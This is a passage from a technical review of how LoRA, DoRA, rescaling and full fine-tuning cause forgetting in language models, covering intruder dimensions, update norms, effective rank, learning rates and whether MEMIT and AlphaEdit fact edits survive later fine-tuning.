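The best result came from the rank-256 math model, where scaling the intruders to 0.3 removed a third of the forgetting and lowered accuracy by 0.1%. The same change lowered the rank-16 math model's accuracy by 15%. Milder scaling, to 0.7, reduced forgetting in all six models and lowered accuracy by at most 2.7%.

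A control experiment in RoBERTa scaled down an original singular vector that was next to the intruder and similar in strength, and forgetting got worse. This rules out the idea that shrinking any strong direction helps, but it doesn't separate the effect of intruders from the effect of the update's norm. Shrinking an intruder undoes part of the update and moves the matrix back toward the original, while shrinking an original direction moves it further away. A better control would have shrunk some other part of the update by the same amount.

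Xie and Alanwar came closer to this control. In Mistral-7B at rank 256, ordinary LoRA training raised the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text (a measure of prediction error) by 4.71. When they retrained the model with a separate cap on $\alpha$ for each matrix, calculated from its critical value, the increase was 1.77, with no loss on the new task. However, lowering $\alpha$ uniformly by the average amount worked about as well, and halving the learning rate reduced the increase to 1.12. Making the whole update smaller was enough, without targeting the matrices most likely to have intruders.

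In another experiment, they scaled up a LoRA update either only in the matrices that their formula placed above the critical value or only in those below it, matching the total norm of the two changes. In Qwen2.5-7B, perplexity rose by 4.20 when they scaled the matrices above the critical value and by 2.69 when they scaled those below it. The ratio of the two increases was similar in Llama-3.1-8B, at about 1.5.

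In Mistral-7B, perplexity reached 9,340 in one case and 39 in the other. But 221 of the model's 224 matrices were above the critical value, so the experiment compared a change to nearly the whole model with one confined to three matrices. The Qwen result is a fairer test because it compared 143 matrices with 53. It suggests that the damage depends on where the update falls as well as on its norm, though the effect of location was moderate.

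The number of intruders also doesn't measure how strong they are. *VeFA* (2025) compared number and strength in each layer of RoBERTa-Large and reports that a moderate number of intruders can account for a large share of the update's size in a layer, or the reverse. The paper proposes a rival to LoRA, but this observation doesn't depend on the new method.

### Six tasks in a row

LoRA usually caused less forgetting than full fine-tuning when Shuttleworth and colleagues trained a model on one task, but more when they trained it on several tasks in a row. In the sequential experiment, they trained RoBERTa on six tasks, merging each LoRA update into the weights before starting the next. After each task, they tested the model on all six, training a fresh output layer for every test so that a mismatched output layer wouldn't look like forgetting.

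Both methods started at about the same accuracy on the first task. As training went on, LoRA lost accuracy on the earlier tasks much faster than full fine-tuning at every rank, and the lowest ranks lost the most. Each task added new intruder dimensions to the LoRA models, while the strongest directions in the fully fine-tuned model stayed close to those in the original model. The paper concludes that the accumulating intruder dimensions caused the extra forgetting.

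This result is strong evidence against the simplest form of the rank hypothesis. At low ranks, even six merged LoRA updates have a combined rank far below the 768 that full fine-tuning could reach in these matrices, yet the lowest-rank update did the most damage. The result is weaker evidence that intruders caused the damage, because the LoRA updates may also have had larger norms.

The choice of $\alpha$ affected intruders and forgetting even when accuracy on the new task did not change. With $\alpha$ fixed at 8, RoBERTa had intruders at every LoRA rank, including very high ones. With $\alpha=2r$, high-rank models had few or no intruders and forgot less. They also had a higher effective rank, which might suggest that spreading an update over more directions protects old behavior.

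Full fine-tuning had the highest effective rank of all, but it forgot more than LoRA after one task and less after six. Shuttleworth and colleagues conclude that effective rank does not account for the differences in behavior. They add that they could not have used a single number for a whole update to find which direction to scale down.

### What intruders can tell us about refusal

These studies measured forgetting through loss on ordinary text and scores on standard benchmarks. None of them tested whether a model still refused harmful requests or kept an edited fact. Refusals make up so little of ordinary text that a model could stop refusing entirely while its loss on that text hardly changed.

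Refusal can probably also fail without intruders, so a low count doesn't guarantee that safety training has survived. In tests by Springer and colleagues, full fine-tuning on 100 math problems made Qwen3-1.7B much more harmful. They did not count intruders, but full fine-tuning almost never creates them in the language models that others have examined. An update along the matrix's strongest directions creates no intruders either, and much of the model's earlier behavior may use those directions.

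The models are another limitation. The interventions on intruders used RoBERTa (2019) and LLaMA2-7B (2023). Xie and Alanwar used newer models, some with much more safety training, but fine-tuned them mostly on math and tested them on prediction error, math problems and common-sense questions.

### Lengths and directions in DoRA

Liu and colleagues compared finished weights in a different way, and the result led them to design DoRA. They treated each column of a weight matrix as an arrow and measured how much fine-tuning changed its length and how much it turned it. For a matrix with $k$ columns $w_n$ that become $w_n'$, the average changes are

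$$\Delta M=\frac1k\sum_{n=1}^{k}\big|\,\lVert w_n'\rVert-\lVert w_n\rVert\,\big|,\qquad \Delta D=\frac1k\sum_{n=1}^{k}\big(1-\cos(w_n',w_n)\big)$$

The analysis covered VL-BART, a model that answers questions about images, at three points during training and at the end. At each checkpoint, every query and value matrix in attention had one value for the change in its columns' length ($\Delta M$) and one for the change in their direction ($\Delta D$). Across the query matrices, the correlation between $\Delta M$ and $\Delta D$ was +0.83 for LoRA, −0.62 for full fine-tuning and −0.31 for DoRA. Matrices whose columns turned more tended to change more in length under LoRA, but less under the other two methods.

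Simple geometry may explain LoRA's pattern. If training adds a vector of length $a$ perpendicular to a column of length $L$, and $a$ is small, the column gets longer by about $a^2/2L$ and $1-\cos$ rises by about $a^2/2L^2$. Both changes grow with $a$, so updates that are mostly perpendicular to the existing columns should produce a positive correlation.

DoRA trains the length and direction of each weight column separately. Only the part of the gradient that points along the column changes its length, and only the perpendicular part changes its direction. For a gradient of a given size, a larger change in one therefore means a smaller change in the other. Liu's group uses this to explain DoRA's negative slope, but the argument covers only a single step from the starting weights.

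Two later papers repeated the measurement. *BiDoRA* (Qin, Zhang and Xie, 2024) found the same signs. It reports a "correlation" of −1.784 for DoRA, but a correlation coefficient can't be below −1, so its figures are presumably slopes. *BoRA* measured rows as well as columns in RoBERTa. Full fine-tuning produced similar results for rows and columns, as did LoRA. DoRA made large changes to column lengths but, like LoRA, only small changes to row lengths, so it only partly resembles full fine-tuning.

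Liu and colleagues interpret the negative slope as a sign that DoRA can learn more than LoRA, and DoRA did score higher on the new tasks. With LLaMA-7B, it averaged 78.4% on eight sets of common-sense questions, against 74.7% for LoRA. The researchers don't claim that DoRA preserves old behavior, and their measurement doesn't show that it does. Full fine-tuning often forgets more than LoRA, so DoRA's resemblance to it could just as well mean that DoRA forgets more too.

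There are also two mathematical reasons not to infer preservation from these numbers. First, the correlation doesn't measure how far the weights moved, since doubling every $\Delta M$ and $\Delta D$ would leave it unchanged. Second, averaging over columns hides which columns changed. In the small matrix from the earlier examples, the update that erases the developer's edit gives $\Delta M=0.12$ and $\Delta D=0.05$, while the update that spares the edit gives much larger values, 1.42 and 0.24.

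Direct counts show little difference between DoRA and LoRA. Shuttleworth's group found intruders in four other LoRA variants but did not test DoRA. Xie and Alanwar did, in one run per model at rank 64 on math data. They also tested rsLoRA, a variant that multiplies $BA$ by $\alpha/\sqrt r$ instead of $\alpha/r$. The tolerance in this table is the factor by which they could multiply the finished update before perplexity on Wikipedia text reached 1.5 times its original value:

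| Method | Mistral-7B: matrices with an intruder | Mistral-7B: tolerance | Qwen2.5-7B: matrices with an intruder | Qwen2.5-7B: tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 66% | 1.61 | 1% | 6.69 |
| DoRA | 64% | 1.68 | 1% | 6.83 |
| rsLoRA | 96% | 0.08 | 66% | 1.64 |

Changing one scaling constant had a large effect, since at rank 64 rsLoRA multiplies the same $BA$ by a constant eight times as large as LoRA's. Training the lengths separately, as DoRA does, barely changed either measure. *Least but not Last* (2026) also found almost no difference between DoRA and LoRA in forgetting itself. In three tests at nearly equal accuracy on the new task, DoRA's forgetting scores were 5.74, 3.52 and 4.31, against 5.45, 3.42 and 4.27 for LoRA, and each gap was within the variation between runs.

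## How much general ability each method loses

DoRA's near tie with LoRA is unusual. Most comparisons of fine-tuning methods on general knowledge and reasoning show clear differences, although some shrink or reverse when the methods have learned the new task equally well.

### LoRA against full fine-tuning

Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, ran the comparison that later work usually starts from. They trained Llama-2-7B on code or math in two ways. Either the model read up to 20 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of raw text, or it practiced on questions with answers. They then averaged its accuracy on three tests of common sense and school science, so a lower score means more forgetting:

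| Training data | After full fine-tuning | After LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Code, raw text | 0.545 | 0.617 (rank 256) |
| Code, questions and answers | 0.414 | 0.509 (rank 64) |
| Math, raw text | 0.613 | 0.616 (rank 256) |
| Math, questions and answers | 0.559 | 0.567 (rank 256) |

LoRA lost 7 to 10 fewer points of accuracy than full fine-tuning after training on code, but the difference was less than one point after training on math at rank 256. Lower LoRA ranks led to less forgetting than higher ones, and longer training generally led to more. The raw math text, which is mostly English sentences, caused the least forgetting.

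Biderman's group also found that it took 10 to 100 times as many directions as the usual LoRA rank to account for 90% of the variance in a full fine-tuning update. This fits the rank hypothesis, but LoRA also learned less than full fine-tuning in these experiments, especially on code, and that alone could explain why it lost less general ability.

In *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), John Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA matches full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets and in reinforcement learning, as long as it adapts the feed-forward matrices and not just attention. It fell behind with large batches, which they attribute to training a product of two matrices rather than to low rank. LoRA's best learning rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning, whatever the rank.

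mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret* repeated part of this on Qwen3-4B with 6,400 examples and also found a factor of about ten, although lower ranks needed lower rates in supervised training. According to Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide for programmers, LoRA can match full fine-tuning with about 67% of the computing.

A high learning rate lets LoRA learn as well as full fine-tuning, but it can also remove LoRA's advantage of forgetting less, as it did in the RoBERTa runs by Shuttleworth and colleagues.

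Which method forgets more can also change from one task to the next. In one test in *Least but not Last*, LoRA and full fine-tuning both reached about 93% accuracy on the new task, but LoRA had a higher forgetting score (6.62 against 5.30). In another, LoRA was more accurate than full fine-tuning (90.1% against 87.6%) and had a much lower forgetting score (0.43 against 2.69). DoRA's forgetting scores were within 0.06 of LoRA's in both tests.

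Changing the adapter's starting values made more difference than using DoRA did. In the first test, a LoRA variant that starts from the strongest pieces of the original matrix had a forgetting score of 4.55. When it started from pieces about two thirds of the way down, ranked by strength, the score was 2.09 and accuracy on the new task was slightly higher. This suggests that the directions an update uses affect forgetting, although the updates may also have differed in norm.

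### Rescaling against LoRA on eight kinds of text

Yao and colleagues tested GAIN, their rescaling method, by training models on eight kinds of text in turn, including medical abstracts, financial text, fiction and film reviews. Each stage used about 200,000 tokens. At the end they measured perplexity on the seven earlier kinds and compared it with the model's perplexity before any fine-tuning. They also trained each model on seven of the kinds and tested it on seven question-answering benchmarks. The table averages the changes on those benchmarks:

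| Model | Perplexity on earlier text, GAIN-FFN | Perplexity on earlier text, LoRA | Benchmark accuracy, GAIN-FFN (points) | Benchmark accuracy, LoRA (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | −12.9% | +17.9% | −1.2 | −2.3 |
| Mistral-7B | −7.0% | +28.0% | 0.0 | −6.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −6.6% | +36.1% | +0.9 | −3.3 |
| Llama-2-13B | −8.8% | +24.0% | +0.2 | −1.6 |
| Llama-2-70B | −8.1% | +19.5% | −0.1 | −6.9 |

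The results for the larger models probably overstate LoRA's disadvantage, because the learning rate was too high for it. Yao and colleagues used a rate of 0.001 throughout. When they trained three of these models on medical text alone, LoRA at that rate raised perplexity on the medical text itself by 1.4% to 8.3%. At 0.0003, LoRA lowered that perplexity by about 4%, more than the smaller version of GAIN did, and perplexity on unrelated stories did not rise. In the eight-stage run, right after training on fiction, Mistral-7B with LoRA was 11.2% worse at predicting fiction than the original model.

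The comparison is fairer on GPT-2 Large, where LoRA learned well at the same learning rate. LoRA lowered perplexity on each new kind of text by 21.4% on average and GAIN-FFN by 17.9%, so GAIN-FFN learned less as well as forgetting less. But when Yao and colleagues tripled GAIN-FFN's learning rate, it learned slightly more than LoRA (21.9%) and still left perplexity on earlier text 6.7% below the original level, while LoRA left it 17.9% above. The higher rate removed about half of GAIN-FFN's improvement on earlier text.

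IA3, which Yao and colleagues did not design, gave a similar result. It lowered perplexity on each new kind of text by 16.4% on average and left perplexity on earlier text 14.2% below the original level.

Most of what LoRA lost in this experiment was what the model had recently learned. Right after GPT-2 Large trained on each of the first seven kinds of text, its perplexity on that text averaged 21.4% below the original level. By the end of training, the average had risen to 17.9% above the original level. With the smaller version of GAIN, the average only rose from 11.1% below to 10.5% below.

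Part of the benefit of rescaling may be a general improvement in the model rather than less forgetting. When Yao and colleagues trained GAIN-FFN separately on five kinds of text, all five sets of scaling factors shared 20% to 40% of their variation. Applying only this shared part kept 81% of the benefit to other kinds of text.

In a test on German, rescaling led to smaller gains than LoRA but also less forgetting. Yao and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large, which had learned mostly from English, first on English Wikipedia and then on German Wikipedia. LoRA lowered perplexity on German by 10.5%, and GAIN-FFN, the rescaling method, lowered it by 7.4%. But the English stage alone had raised perplexity on German by 18.1% under LoRA and only 0.4% under GAIN-FFN.

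LoRA's losses also depended heavily on the data. With nineteen kinds of text instead of eight, LoRA's perplexity on earlier text ended 2.0% below the original level, so it no longer forgot on average. GAIN-FFN's perplexity ended 14.7% below. In another eight-stage run, Yao and colleagues kept 16 passages from each earlier kind of text and mixed them into later training. LoRA then matched GAIN-FFN on earlier text and learned the new text better. LoRA can therefore avoid this forgetting without a change to the form of its update.

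GAIN-FFN turned the strongest input directions less than LoRA did (their mean overlap with the original directions was 0.91, against 0.53 for LoRA), and its updates also had a smaller norm. Either could explain the difference between the methods. The learning-rate tests on GAIN-FFN give some support to the norm explanation. As the rate rose from 0.001 to 0.01, the scaling factors moved further from 1 and the model did steadily worse on earlier text, although the form of the update stayed the same. But factors further from 1 can also turn the strong directions more, so these tests don't rule out the overlap explanation.

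### DoRA and LoRA on the same sequence

Yao and colleagues compared DoRA and LoRA on the same eight-stage test, using each method to train the attention output matrices of GPT-2 Large at rank 8. Perplexity on earlier text ended 14.2% above its original level with DoRA and 11.7% above with LoRA. The models learned the new text about equally well, with average improvements of 24.2% with DoRA and 24.3% with LoRA.

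Training the column lengths separately did not protect earlier abilities here, and it may have made forgetting slightly worse. The 2.5-point gap is larger than the variation between LoRA runs with different random seeds (standard deviation 0.5) but smaller than the effect of text order. Rank-one LoRA left perplexity 17.9% above the original level with one order and 12.2% above it with another.

Changing LoRA's rank also had little effect. On the attention output matrices, the increase was 12.2% at rank 1, 11.7% at rank 8 and 13.3% at rank 16. When Yao and colleagues trained all four kinds of attention matrix instead of one, it was 21.6% at rank 8 and 27.4% at rank 16. The choice of matrices therefore mattered more than the rank or the choice between LoRA and DoRA.

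### Why more rank and more effective rank can have opposite effects

In *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off*, Sawada and Goyal (2026) found a clearer effect of rank. They trained a set of feed-forward matrices in Qwen2.5-0.5B on a mixture of math problems, Czech–English translation and instructions in Hausa, a West African language. They measured forgetting by perplexity on Wikipedia text.

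LoRA used much less rank than they gave it. At a nominal rank of 512 the effective rank was 265, and at 896, the highest rank these matrices can have, it was 361. Sawada and Goyal therefore added a term to the training objective that rewards a more even spread of singular values. It uses a different version of effective rank, which is quicker to compute:

$$\text{erank}_2=\frac{\big(\sum_i\sigma_i^2\big)^2}{\sum_i\sigma_i^4}$$

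For singular values of 3 and 1 this gives $100/82\approx1.22$, and for two equal values it gives 2. Here are the results without the extra term and with a small amount of it:

| LoRA rank | Effective rank, without / with | Training perplexity, without / with | Wikipedia perplexity, without / with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.0 / 4.0 | 6.10 / 6.09 | 13.6 / 13.6 |
| 16 | 9.7 / 16.0 | 5.42 / 5.39 | 13.8 / 13.6 |
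| 128 | 74 / 127 | 4.61 / 4.61 | 14.2 / 13.9 |
| 256 | 145 / 251 | 4.45 / 4.47 | 14.7 / 14.1 |
| 512 | 265 / 474 | 4.38 / 4.31 | 15.5 / 14.5 |
| 896 | 361 / 668 | 4.77 / 4.38 | 19.6 / 15.3 |

For comparison, Wikipedia perplexity was 13.0 after training with a version of TinyLoRA that had only one trainable parameter and learned very little of the mixture.

Forgetting increased with rank, but at any fixed rank above 4, it decreased when the update spread more evenly (that is, had a higher effective rank). Raising the rank also raised the effective rank, but forgetting could still increase because a higher rank can also make the update larger.

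If all directions matter equally to an old behavior, the curvature formula gives the damage as half the sum of the squared singular values. A rank-2 update with singular values 2 and 1 does 2.5 units of damage. A rank-4 update with singular values 3, 1, 1 and 1 does 6 units, because it is larger. If the rank-4 update instead has four singular values of 1.5, their sum is still 6 and its effective rank rises from 3.5 to 4, but the damage falls to 4.5.

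The damage falls in this example only because evening out the singular values lowered the norm. If the norm had stayed the same, with four singular values of about 1.73, the damage would still be 6. Spreading an update more evenly across directions without changing its norm reduces damage only if the strongest directions were especially harmful, or if damage grows faster than the square of a singular value.

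The experiment's settings make it plausible that the norm of the update grows with the rank $r$. Sawada and Goyal set $\alpha$ to $2r$, so if the entries of $B$ and $A$ keep the same typical size, the norm grows in proportion to $\sqrt r$. The reward for evenly spread singular values doesn't depend on the norm, since doubling every singular value leaves it unchanged, but it could still lead training to a smaller update.

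Sawada and Goyal also tried a version of LoRA that caps the spectral norm but doesn't reward even spread. At rank 896, it reached a Wikipedia perplexity of 15.7, almost as good as the 15.3 with the reward, and it learned the mixture about equally well. They acknowledge that their experiments don't separate the effect of effective rank from that of norm.

Effective rank also fails to predict forgetting across methods. PiSSA, the LoRA variant that starts from the strongest pieces of the original matrix, had an effective rank of 816 at nominal rank 896, more than twice that of ordinary LoRA. Its Wikipedia perplexity was 21.6, worse than LoRA's 19.6, though it also learned the mixture better. Intruder directions, which have no close match in the original matrix, don't explain the results either, because they accounted for about 96% or 97% of the total of the fine-tuned singular values with or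 without the reward.

Sawada and Goyal compared LoRA at the highest possible rank with training the same matrices directly in Llama-3.2-3B. The two methods learned the mixture equally well, with training perplexities of 3.98, but Wikipedia perplexity was 18.5 after LoRA and 13.9 after direct training. Because LoRA can make any update at that rank, the difference must come from how training reached the update, which includes the learning rate as well as LoRA's use of two matrices instead of one.

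The effect of rank may be weaker in large models. In OLMo-2-13B, Wikipedia perplexity was 5.69 at rank 128 and 5.70 at rank 512, and rewarding even spread lowered it by less than 0.1. Forgetting rises steadily with rank in some of these models but not all. Yao and colleagues saw almost no trend between ranks 1 and 16 in GPT-2 Large, while in the solvable two-layer model, forgetting kept rising after the rank exceeded what the new task needed.

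### Limiting the norm directly

If large updates cause forgetting, capping their size should prevent some of it. In *Can Spectral-Clipping Enable Better Learning While Forgetting Less for Low-Rank Adaptation?*, Wi and Park (2026) introduced SCLoRA, which writes the LoRA update as $U\Sigma V^\top$ and trains all three parts. After each step, it caps the update's singular values at a limit based on the singular values of the original matrix.

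They trained RoBERTa on two classification tasks and then tested how often it could still predict hidden words in a collection of books, which is close to its original training. They also trained LLaMA-7B and LLaMA2-7B on common-sense questions and measured perplexity on older books:

| Model and new task | Measure of earlier ability | Before | LoRA (spectral norm) | SCLoRA (spectral norm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
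| RoBERTa, paraphrases | Accuracy, higher is better | 61.6% | 3.8% (3.39) | 32.0% (0.94) |
| RoBERTa, film reviews | Accuracy, higher is better | 61.6% | 32.4% (12.12) | 51.3% (0.45) |
| LLaMA-7B, common sense | Perplexity, lower is better | 6.66 | 8.69 (13.16) | 7.79 (5.09) |
| LLaMA2-7B, common sense | Perplexity, lower is better | 6.61 | 11.36 (21.46) | 8.29 (8.70) |

SCLoRA caused less forgetting in every case and also did better on the new tasks, so it didn't preserve earlier abilities by learning less. Within each row, the smaller update preserved more of the model's earlier abilities.

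Across tasks, an update's spectral norm was a poor predictor of how much general ability the model lost. The LoRA update for film reviews had a norm of 12.12, and RoBERTa then predicted 32.4% of hidden words correctly. The SCLoRA update for paraphrases had a norm of only 0.94, about a thirteenth as large, yet accuracy was almost the same at 32.0%. The direction of the update or its spread across layers must therefore matter as well.

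Clipping also accounted for only part of the improvement. Wi and Park tested a version with trained singular values and perpendicular directions but no clipping. After fine-tuning on film reviews, RoBERTa correctly predicted 49.7% of hidden words using this version, and 51.3% when clipping was added. Clipping made a larger difference after fine-tuning on paraphrases, where it raised accuracy from 17.6% to 32.0%.

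They support the method with a theorem that larger singular values reduce how probable the new weights are, given the earlier training. As they state it, the theorem is wrong for small updates. If the curvature is 1 in every direction and the update has norm 1, the log probability falls by 0.5, but the theorem requires it to fall by at least 1. A correct version is

$$\tfrac12\,\delta^\top F\delta\;\ge\;\tfrac12\,\lambda_{\min}(F)\,\lVert\delta\rVert^2$$

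where $\lambda_{\min}(F)$ is the smallest curvature in any direction. In a large network this is usually close to zero, since many weight changes barely affect the output. The bound then allows a large update to do almost no damage, so it doesn't show that growth in the norm must cause forgetting.

There may also be a threshold below which an update does little harm. Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard (2024) studied a simplified mathematical model of attention in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics*. Their analysis suggests that the model switches fairly suddenly from remembering to forgetting as the norm of the update grows, and that a similar switch occurs as the number of layers grows.

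### Penalizing changes to important weights

A penalty on the size of the update applies equally in all directions. If forgetting depends on how much the update overlaps with important directions, a penalty that falls mainly on those directions should preserve as much general ability while allowing more learning. Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues (2025) tested this on Llama-3.2-3B with a method called LaLoRA in *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*.

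They first ran the model on a small batch from each of three sets of common-sense and science questions. For every entry of $A$ and $B$, they squared the gradient to estimate how much changing that entry would affect the answers. Then they trained the model on grade-school math at rank 16, with a penalty on each entry's change in proportion to its estimated importance. The same three question sets measured forgetting:

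| Method | Accuracy on earlier questions | Accuracy on math |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 60.9% | 24.8% |
| LoRA with an equal penalty on all entries, mild | 63.3% | 24.8% |
| LoRA with an equal penalty on all entries, strong | 65.7% | 18.4% |
| LaLoRA, mild | 63.5% | 25.3% |
| LaLoRA, strong | 64.9% | 24.0% |

At the mild setting, weighting the penalty by importance made no clear difference. The equal penalty recovered 2.4 points of earlier accuracy without reducing learning, and LaLoRA recovered 2.6. Importance mattered more at the strong setting, where LaLoRA recovered 4 points and lost less than one point on math, while the equal penalty recovered 4.8 but lost more than 6. Keeping the update small was therefore enough for modest protection, but stronger protection without a large loss of learning required some knowledge of which weights mattered.

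LaLoRA probably captures that knowledge only roughly. Sliwa and colleagues estimate importance before training, when $B$ is zero and the gradient for $A$ is therefore zero too. Every entry of $A$ gets zero importance, so the penalty limits changes only to $B$. Training can still change which input directions $A$ responds to, but the importance values for $B$ were computed for the original directions.

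The test also favored the method somewhat, because the questions used to set the penalty came from the same collections as those used to measure forgetting. But estimating importance from a single question set, such as one on resolving pronouns, also reduced forgetting on the other two.

Yao and colleagues tried a similar penalty, called elastic weight consolidation, on LoRA in their eight-stage test. With the penalty, perplexity on earlier text ended 5.3% below the original instead of 11.7% above it, while the average improvement on new text fell only from 24.3% to 21.5%. GAIN-FFN achieved similar results at its higher learning rate, although with a different order of texts. LoRA with a suitable penalty can therefore preserve about as much as rescaling does when both learn equally well.

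### Changes in the weights and changes in the outputs

Norm and effective rank both measure the weights. In the small image network that Shenfeld and colleagues studied, the shift in the model's outputs on the new task predicted forgetting much better than the norm of the update.

The curvature formula suggests a reason. For a small update, the output shift, measured as KL divergence, is about

$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{new}}\approx\tfrac12\,\delta^\top F_{\text{new}}\,\delta$$

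where $F_{\text{new}}$ is the Fisher matrix on the new task's inputs. The damage to earlier behavior has the same form, but with a Fisher matrix for the old inputs. If the two kinds of input depend on the weights in similar ways, the output shift will predict forgetting well. The norm leaves out this information because it weights every direction equally. This could also explain why the output shift predicted forgetting less well in language models, where the inputs for the new task may differ much more from those behind the earlier abilities.

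Shenfeld and colleagues, who mainly compared training procedures, found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning at the same performance on the new task. They attribute this to training the model on its own answers, which leads to solutions close to its original outputs. Two runs with the same parameterization can therefore cause very different amounts of forgetting if their training data differs.

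### What happens when the learning rates are tuned

Many LoRA variants look better than plain LoRA partly because their designers tested both at one learning rate. *Learning Rate Matters* searched for the best rate for LoRA and each of several variants, then compared them. The best rate differed between methods, but their best scores on math and code were within about 1% to 2% of one another. These scores measure learning rather than forgetting. But if two variants learn equally well, a claim that one forgets less also needs a comparison at tuned rates.

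The GAIN experiments allow one such comparison. Yao and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large on medical abstracts alone at several learning rates:

| Method and learning rate | Perplexity on medical text | Perplexity on Wikipedia | Accuracy on easy science questions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIN-FFN, 0.001 | −5.1% | +0.1% | −0.7 |
| GAIN-FFN, 0.003 | −8.3% | +1.0% | −1.1 |
| LoRA, 0.0003 | −3.2% | +0.1% | −0.1 |
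| LoRA, 0.001 | −7.4% | +1.1% | −1.2 |
| LoRA, 0.01 | −7.7% | +10.4% | −4.7 |

GAIN-FFN with a learning rate of 0.003 and LoRA with a learning rate of 0.001 learned about the same amount and had almost identical forgetting. Raising LoRA's learning rate to 0.01 barely improved learning but made forgetting on Wikipedia text nearly ten times as large. On a single task, the learning rate affected forgetting far more than the choice between GAIN-FFN's rescaling and LoRA did.

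In the eight-stage sequence, a lower learning rate narrowed the gap between rank-one LoRA and GAIN-FFN but did not close it. Yao and colleagues trained rank-one LoRA at 0.0003 for five times as many steps, so that it learned about as much as GAIN-FFN did at its default rate. LoRA's perplexity on earlier text then ended 7.2% above the original level instead of 17.9%, while GAIN-FFN's ended 12.9% below the original level. For rank-8 LoRA on the same matrices, perplexity on earlier text ended higher at the lower rate, at 14.0% above the original level instead of 11.7%.

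## Whether edited facts survive later fine-tuning

The loss of an edited fact is easier to trace than a loss of general ability, where it is hard to tell which part of the update caused it. An editing program computes the edit with a formula, so an experimenter can know which matrices the edit changed, how large the change was and how many directions it used.

### How MEMIT and AlphaEdit write a fact

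*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) introduced MEMIT, which can write thousands of facts into a model at once. MEMIT and its later variant AlphaEdit change the last feed-forward matrix in a few chosen layers, such as layers 4 to 8 in Llama2-7B. Both methods treat this matrix as a lookup table that maps keys to values. For "the mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux", the key is the matrix's input vector, and the value is the output that leads the model to answer "French". To change the answer to "English", the method finds a value that would produce the new answer, then solves for an update to the matrix that maps the old key to that value.

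Let the columns of $K$ be the keys of the new facts and the columns of $V$ the wanted outputs. Let $K_0$ hold keys for existing knowledge, which experimenters usually estimate from 100,000 facts in Wikipedia. MEMIT's update is

$$\Delta W = R K^\top\,(K_0K_0^\top + KK^\top)^{-1},\qquad R = V - WK$$

$R$ is the difference between the wanted and current outputs, and MEMIT spreads the correction over the chosen layers. Since $K$ has one column per fact, the rank of the update can't exceed the number of facts. The inverse weakens the update along directions that existing keys use heavily, but some interference remains.

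Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, remove most of that interference by projecting the update onto directions that existing keys hardly use. Existing facts then produce almost the same outputs as before. Take the small matrix before the developer's edit, with 3 and 2 on the diagonal. Suppose an existing fact has the key $(1,0)$, a new fact has the key $(1,1)$, and the new fact's output should change by $(1,0)$. Leaving out a size penalty that AlphaEdit adds, the smallest update that does this and the projected one are

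$$\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The first edit also changes the existing fact's output by $(0.5,0)$. The second, which is the edit from the earlier examples, doesn't change that output but has a larger norm, 1 instead of 0.71.

### Edits after LoRA, DoRA and full fine-tuning

Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?*, tested whether such edits last. They edited 100, 1,000 or 10,000 facts in GPT-J, GPT2-XL, Llama2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, then fine-tuned the models, mainly on 170,000 common-sense questions. The study had 216 configurations, including some for a DeepSeek model on which editing worked too poorly for fine-tuning to be worthwhile.

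The facts came from two collections. In zsRE the model has to produce the new answer. In CounterFact it only has to give a false new answer a higher probability than the true one. These are the success rates on zsRE with 1,000 edits, in percent:

| Model and editing method | Never edited | Edited | Then LoRA | Then DoRA | Then full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 23.5 | 99.1 | 84.5 | 85.3 | 98.7 |
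| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 23.5 | 99.3 | 84.7 | 81.7 | 99.0 |
| GPT2-XL, MEMIT | 32.8 | 77.9 | 43.5 | 45.2 | 81.2 |
| GPT2-XL, AlphaEdit | 32.8 | 93.1 | 54.5 | 55.1 | 24.7 |
| Llama2, MEMIT | 45.6 | 51.4 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 10.2 |
| Llama2, AlphaEdit | 45.6 | 93.2 | 50.5 | 51.5 | 24.4 |

Averaged over these three models and all three edit counts, full fine-tuning lowered the zsRE success rate by 38% of its value, while LoRA and DoRA each lowered it by just under 30%. Cheng and colleagues conclude that full fine-tuning erases markedly more edits. But the 38% average is not representative of either GPT-J, where full fine-tuning's average loss was 4.5%, or Llama2, where it was 74%.

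The full fine-tuning runs also seem to have gone badly. Random guessing on the eight common-sense tests would give about 35% accuracy. Unedited GPT-J reached 37% after full fine-tuning and 64% after LoRA. The edited Llama2 models reached only 26% to 41% after full fine-tuning, while an unedited Llama2 reached 80% with LoRA.

Llama2 lost much more than its edits in these runs. The unedited model preferred the false CounterFact answer 11% of the time before fine-tuning and 45% of the time after full fine-tuning, which is close to chance. The edited versions ended at 47% to 49%, and their accuracy on neighboring, unedited facts fell to about 52%. Because the models no longer distinguished true answers from false ones, these results can't show whether full fine-tuning is especially damaging to edits. GPT-J had the opposite problem, since it kept its edits but learned almost nothing from fine-tuning.

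The LoRA runs are more informative, at least in GPT-J and Llama2, where the models learned the new task. The edits also appear to survive less well in these runs after accounting for the answers an unedited model already gets right. AlphaEdit raised Llama2's zsRE score by 47.6 points, but after LoRA, the edited model scored only 3.5 points higher than an unedited model with the same fine-tuning, so about 93% of the benefit was gone. By the same calculation, LoRA removed only about 19% of MEMIT's benefit in GPT-J.

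These experiments used LoRA with a rank of only 8, so even a low-rank update can erase most of a thousand edits in one model while sparing most of them in another.

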